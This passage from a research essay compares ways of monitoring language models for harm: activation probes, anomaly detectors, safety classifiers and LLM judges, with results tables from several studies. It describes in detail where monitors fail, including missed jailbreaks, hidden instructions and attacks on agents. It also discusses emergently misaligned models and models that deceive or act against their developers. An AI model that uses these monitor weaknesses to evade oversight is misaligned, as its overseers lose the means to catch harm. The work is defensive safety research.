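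A model might also do harm without recognising it as harm. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studies models that became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning. One probe detected harmful behaviour, and another detected how a model assessed itself. Within each model, the two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, and neither probe worked reliably on the other's task, although both transferred well between models. A monitor that reads a model's self-assessment could therefore miss harmful behaviour. However, the two probes were trained on different kinds of text, which could explain some of the failure.

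Orgad and colleagues tested generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harm as separate abilities by putting different instructions before the same harmful requests. Their pruned models could still recognise harm after losing much of the ability to produce it. A model that did harm without recognising it would show the opposite pattern, so their result shows only that the two abilities can be separated.

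The most serious weakness arises when a model knows how to cause harm but has never learned that the method is dangerous. A model can learn a reaction from chemistry textbooks that never mention its use as a weapon. It can then explain the reaction, but a probe for danger may have nothing to detect. A probe for the chemistry would still work, but it would also flag students and chemists.

So the competence argument is convincing for concepts a model lacks entirely but weak for concepts it partly knows, which are probably more common in large models trained on much of the internet.

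### Familiar material as the larger gap

On the rival view, developers should worry more about dual-use material, which has both harmful and legitimate uses. Models have learned this material well and get many requests about it. In Schwarz's tests, simple probes trained on broad data blocked most of the matched legitimate requests, while more elaborate probes missed many of the harmful ones. Some of these errors occur because a request doesn't always reveal the user's intent or authorisation, not because of how models encode concepts.

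Suppose a service receives 10,000 legitimate requests about computer security, 100 requests for help with familiar attacks and one for help with a new attack. With Schwarz's rates, a simple probe would block at least 6,900 of the legitimate requests, and a more elaborate one would miss 33 to 80 of the familiar attacks. If it also missed the new attack, that attack would have to do 33 to 80 times as much damage as a typical familiar one to matter as much as all the familiar attacks it missed. A new way to break widely used cryptography might do that much damage, but a new style of phishing email almost certainly wouldn't.

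The case for the dual-use gap is currently stronger because it is based on direct measurements, whereas the case for novel threats combines results from separate experiments. To compare them, researchers would need to measure the miss rate separately for rare and common harms, counting only requests that the model can actually help with. If the miss rate were no higher for rare harms, the competence argument would mostly hold.

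O'Brien and colleagues' public models could provide a first test. Researchers could put the same biology papers into the prompts of a filtered and an unfiltered model, so that both could answer, and then run probes trained beforehand on matched harmful and legitimate questions. If the probes missed many more harmful questions in the filtered model, novelty to the model would itself be a problem. The test wouldn't show how much damage each miss causes. Researchers would need records of real misuse to measure that, and AI companies hold most of those records.

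### Which remedy suits which kind of novelty

| Remedy | New to the model | New to overseers | New combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for each new harm | Works if the activations carry the harm | Works only after discovery | Works best with matched examples |
| Probes for deception or concealment | Works if the model or user hides something | Same | Same |
| Flagging unusual activations | Likely to flag harmless novelties too | Works if the activations look unusual | Works if harmless text rarely combines the parts |
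| Separate text classifier | Works if the classifier knows the subject | Works if the text resembles known harms | Works if the classifier relates the parts |
| Teaching the model the concept | May create a usable direction | Works only after discovery | May help the model relate the parts |

Once overseers know about a harm, labelling examples of it is the approach with the best evidence. Schwarz's probes did far better after training on matched pairs, though so did simple word counts. As Wu and Wei point out, the labelling has to be repeated for each new harm area. The labelled examples can also be dangerous, since realistic requests that exploit the cryptographic weaknesses might reveal what Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to keep secret.

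Probing for something that many harms have in common, such as deception or concealment, avoids the need for examples of each harm. One probe could in principle cover several harms, including some nobody has thought of. This assumes that a model acting against its developers' wishes forms a detectable representation of its intent to deceive. Tyagi and Heimersheim call this assumption plausible but debated.

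In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained others. They trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements and tested whether it detected the shortcut. The probe's average AUROC in Mistral 7B was only 0.64, with 0.74 on questions about which hemisphere a city is in and 0.45 on addition.

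A similar probe had worked much better in an earlier experiment on deliberately deceptive models. Johnston and colleagues' models gave wrong answers because of a bad rule, and they may not have represented those answers as false. A broad probe may therefore detect lies but miss harm that involves no lying, such as an honest answer to a poisoner's question.

### Flagging unusual activations

Anomaly detection needs no harmful examples at all. The developer records activations on harmless text and flags anything far from them. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

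$$D^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average harmless activation and $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances. It measures how far an activation is from the average relative to the normal variation in each direction.

This can catch some combinations that a linear probe can't. In the earlier example, Alice's and Bob's harmless requests about their own accounts lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose the average is (0, 0), each number has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Then $D^2$ is about 1 for the harmless request (1, 1) and 20 for the harmful request (1, −1). But Alice's request would get the same high score if Bob had given her permission.

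A detector built without harmful examples has no information about which direction matters. Suppose a harm moves activations by 6 standard deviations along one of 4,096 independent directions. A probe that reads this direction would almost never rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one. The Mahalanobis distance also adds up random variation from all the other directions, so its AUROC would be only about 0.61. With only 20 directions in total, it would be above 0.99.

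Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, try to get closer to the favourable case. Using about 206,000 harmless examples per model, they train a sparse autoencoder and group examples that activate similar dictionary entries. Within such groups, about 20 directions typically explained 90% of the variation in three of the models. Their simpler detector keeps only the set $M$ of entries that are active most often in harmless text and scores a new example by

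$$s = \sum_{j\in M} |z_j-\mu_{c,j}| ,$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of entry $j$ and $\mu_{c,j}$ is its average in the nearest group.

The table compares this detector with a linear probe trained on labelled harmful examples. The "caught" columns give results at a 5% false alarm rate. For the last column, Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text that the detector had not been trained on.

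| Model | Probe, AUROC | Detector, AUROC | Probe, caught | Detector, caught | Detector, AUROC with unfamiliar harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.762 | 87.6% | 28.7% | 0.265 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 96.4% | 67.5% | 0.522 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.972 | 0.937 | 90.5% | 45.7% | 0.712 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.915 | 95.7% | 42.9% | 0.386 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.990 | 0.900 | 94.8% | 53.5% | 0.750 |
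| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.856 | 94.2% | 26.4% | 0.454 |

The AUROCs in the larger models are respectable for a method that uses no harmful examples, but the detector catches far fewer harmful cases than the probe. The last column is more worrying because the AUROC fell below 0.5 in three of the six models, which means the detector usually scored harmless text as more unusual than harmful text.

Chen and colleagues largely fixed this by adjusting the scores within each group, using labels for 1% of the harmful and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless examples. The AUROC rose to between 0.96 and 0.99. However, those labels came from the same harms and sources as the test, so this doesn't show that the detector would work on a new harm or a new kind of harmless text.

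There are two further reasons to doubt that the detector would catch a novel harm. It ignores dictionary entries that are rare in harmless text, so it probably discards any entry specific to one harm. Chen and colleagues also read the activation at the end of the model's own response. Chat models refuse many harmful requests, so the detector may be partly detecting refusals, and a model won't refuse a new harm it doesn't recognise.

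Other tests suggest that these detectors respond mostly to the unusual form of an input. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that needs only 200 clean examples. The gap between it and a better-performing detector trained on labelled attacks was largest on plainly worded harmful requests and smallest on a well-known jailbreak template. The overall gap was about a third as large on a 48-layer Qwen2.5 model as on a 28-layer one, so it may be smaller in larger models.

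*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. Its method finds the main direction along which the activations of 200 safe prompts vary, then flags any prompt whose activation makes an unusual angle with that direction. It detected harmful prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.937 in six versions of two Qwen models with 0.5 and 0.8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues' methods all scored below 0.80 on a larger Qwen model, so the difference may come mainly from the choice of prompts.

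Johnston and colleagues tested anomaly detectors on their models with faulty shortcuts and found that none worked across all models and tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC was 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic tasks but 0.53 on judging sentiment. No detector did well where normal and shortcut prompts were barely linearly separable, so anomaly detection has trouble with weakly encoded concepts, just as probes do.

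Their detectors did better when also trained on unlabelled examples from the test setting. The best average AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 in Llama and from 0.85 to 0.94 in Mistral. Anomaly detection may therefore be better at finding a new problem that recurs than at stopping it the first time it appears. For now, it seems most useful for choosing which conversations people should review and label.

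### Classifiers that read the text

A separate text classifier doesn't depend on what the monitored model represents. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B with LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, and with Llama-3.1-8B itself when asked to judge the prompt. Each test used a dataset that the probe had not been trained on.

| Share flagged | LlamaGuard | Llama as judge | Linear probe |
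|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 97.4% | 85.8% | 64.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 60.0% | 59.5% |
| Instructions hidden in data | 27.4% | 7.1% | 53.1% |
| Attacks on agents with tools | – | 21.5% | 91.5% |
| Harmless prompts | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |

The probe and LlamaGuard have different strengths, so combining them helps with plain harmful requests. If a developer flags a prompt whenever either one does, the pair catches at least 97% of these requests, and false alarms rise to at most 6.7%. Lowering the probe's threshold instead, until its false alarm rate is 6.8%, catches only 70%. Combining them has no such benefit for jailbreaks, because the pair would catch about 71% if their misses were independent, and the lower threshold alone also catches 71%.

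These are familiar attacks, and a classifier also has gaps. If its training text comes from the same years as the monitored model's, both may lack the same new concept. Reading the text doesn't solve the dual-use problem either. Schwarz also used the broad data to train classifiers that only count words or short strings of letters, and they too got worse on matched pairs.

A language model acting as judge has a clear advantage for a new harm, because overseers can describe the harm in its instructions without collecting examples. But its performance depends heavily on the wording. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a judge tested with four different wordings caught between 11% and 93% of hidden instructions, and at 93% it also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. Like any separate classifier, a judge also needs far more computation than a probe.

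### Teaching the model what a filter would remove

The remaining option is to change what the model represents. Li and colleagues' experiment with toxic posts is the best evidence that this can work. For a dangerous subject such as virology, the same approach would mean training the model on the material that O'Brien and colleagues removed.

O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between facts and tendencies suggests a compromise in which a developer could show the model examples of bad behaviour but still filter out laboratory methods. This would help with monitoring for rudeness or deception. It would help less with a probe that has to separate dangerous biology from legitimate biology, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models couldn't separate medical specialties well.

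Circuit breaking creates a similar conflict in a finished model, because it is meant to erase linearly encoded information about harmful text. A probe trained before circuit breaking would probably stop working, although a new probe might easily detect the scrambled representations.

For a model whose weights anyone can download, filtering the training data is more useful than a good probe, because attackers won't run the probe. A company that keeps its model on its own servers has a harder choice. It could train the model on text that names a danger and explains why it matters but leaves out the methods. This might create a usable direction without helping an attacker much, but nobody seems to have tested it on a dangerous subject.

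The company could also filter dangerous knowledge out of the main model's training data and give it only to a separate classifier, which never answers users. That classifier would itself need protection from theft. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting the model draw on a database of dual-use knowledge only in trusted users' sessions. The company could then record which documents the model retrieves, and that record doesn't depend on how the model encodes them.
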